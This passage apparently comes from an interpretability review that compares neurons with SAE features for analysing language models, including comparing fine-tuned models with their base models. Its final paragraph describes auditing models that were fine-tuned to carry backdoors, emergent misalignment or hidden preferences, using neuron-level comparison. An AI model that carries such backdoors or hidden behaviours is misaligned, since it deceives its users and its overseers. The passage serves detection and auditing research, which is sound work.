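*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) later made the claim more precise with tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Removing the weakest 92.2% of its expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the loss by only 2.9%, so the model's predictions depend mostly on the strongest 7.8%. Given only a neuron's description, a judge model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy comparison, because random text is usually about something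 else. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons have several meanings, though most have one role or one that clearly dominates.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look at a neuron's output instead of what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password cracker and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes the word "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. In about 1% or less of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

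For comparing two versions of a model, neurons have real advantages over a dictionary. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons,

$$m = \sum_j n_j\,w_j,$$

where $n_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the fixed vector that it writes to the residual stream. This sum has no reconstruction error apart from any constant bias. No random seed decides which neurons exist after the model has been trained, and neuron 500 in the fine-tuned model grew out of neuron 500 in the starting model. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that neurons describe a computation as sparsely as SAE features do. About a hundred of them were enough to control a model's behaviour on a standard test of subject–verb agreement.

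But the argument for studying directions in the residual stream doesn't depend on superposition, so it holds even if Cammarata is right. A concept such as refusal can lie along one direction without belonging to any one neuron. If fine-tuning strengthens that direction through small changes to 300 neurons, an SAE may show one large change where a ranking of neurons shows 300 small ones. LoRA training that updates only the attention matrices, as in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, would leave every $w_j$ unchanged, so its effects on the neurons would appear only in their activations.

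*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) applies the idea to fine-tuning. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with its counterpart in the base model. The fine-tuned models had backdoors, emergent misalignment or preferences picked up from seemingly unrelated data. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, much as Galichin and colleagues argue for SAE features. Steering with neurons also worked about as well as trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Classifiers of this kind also beat SAEs in the probing tests.
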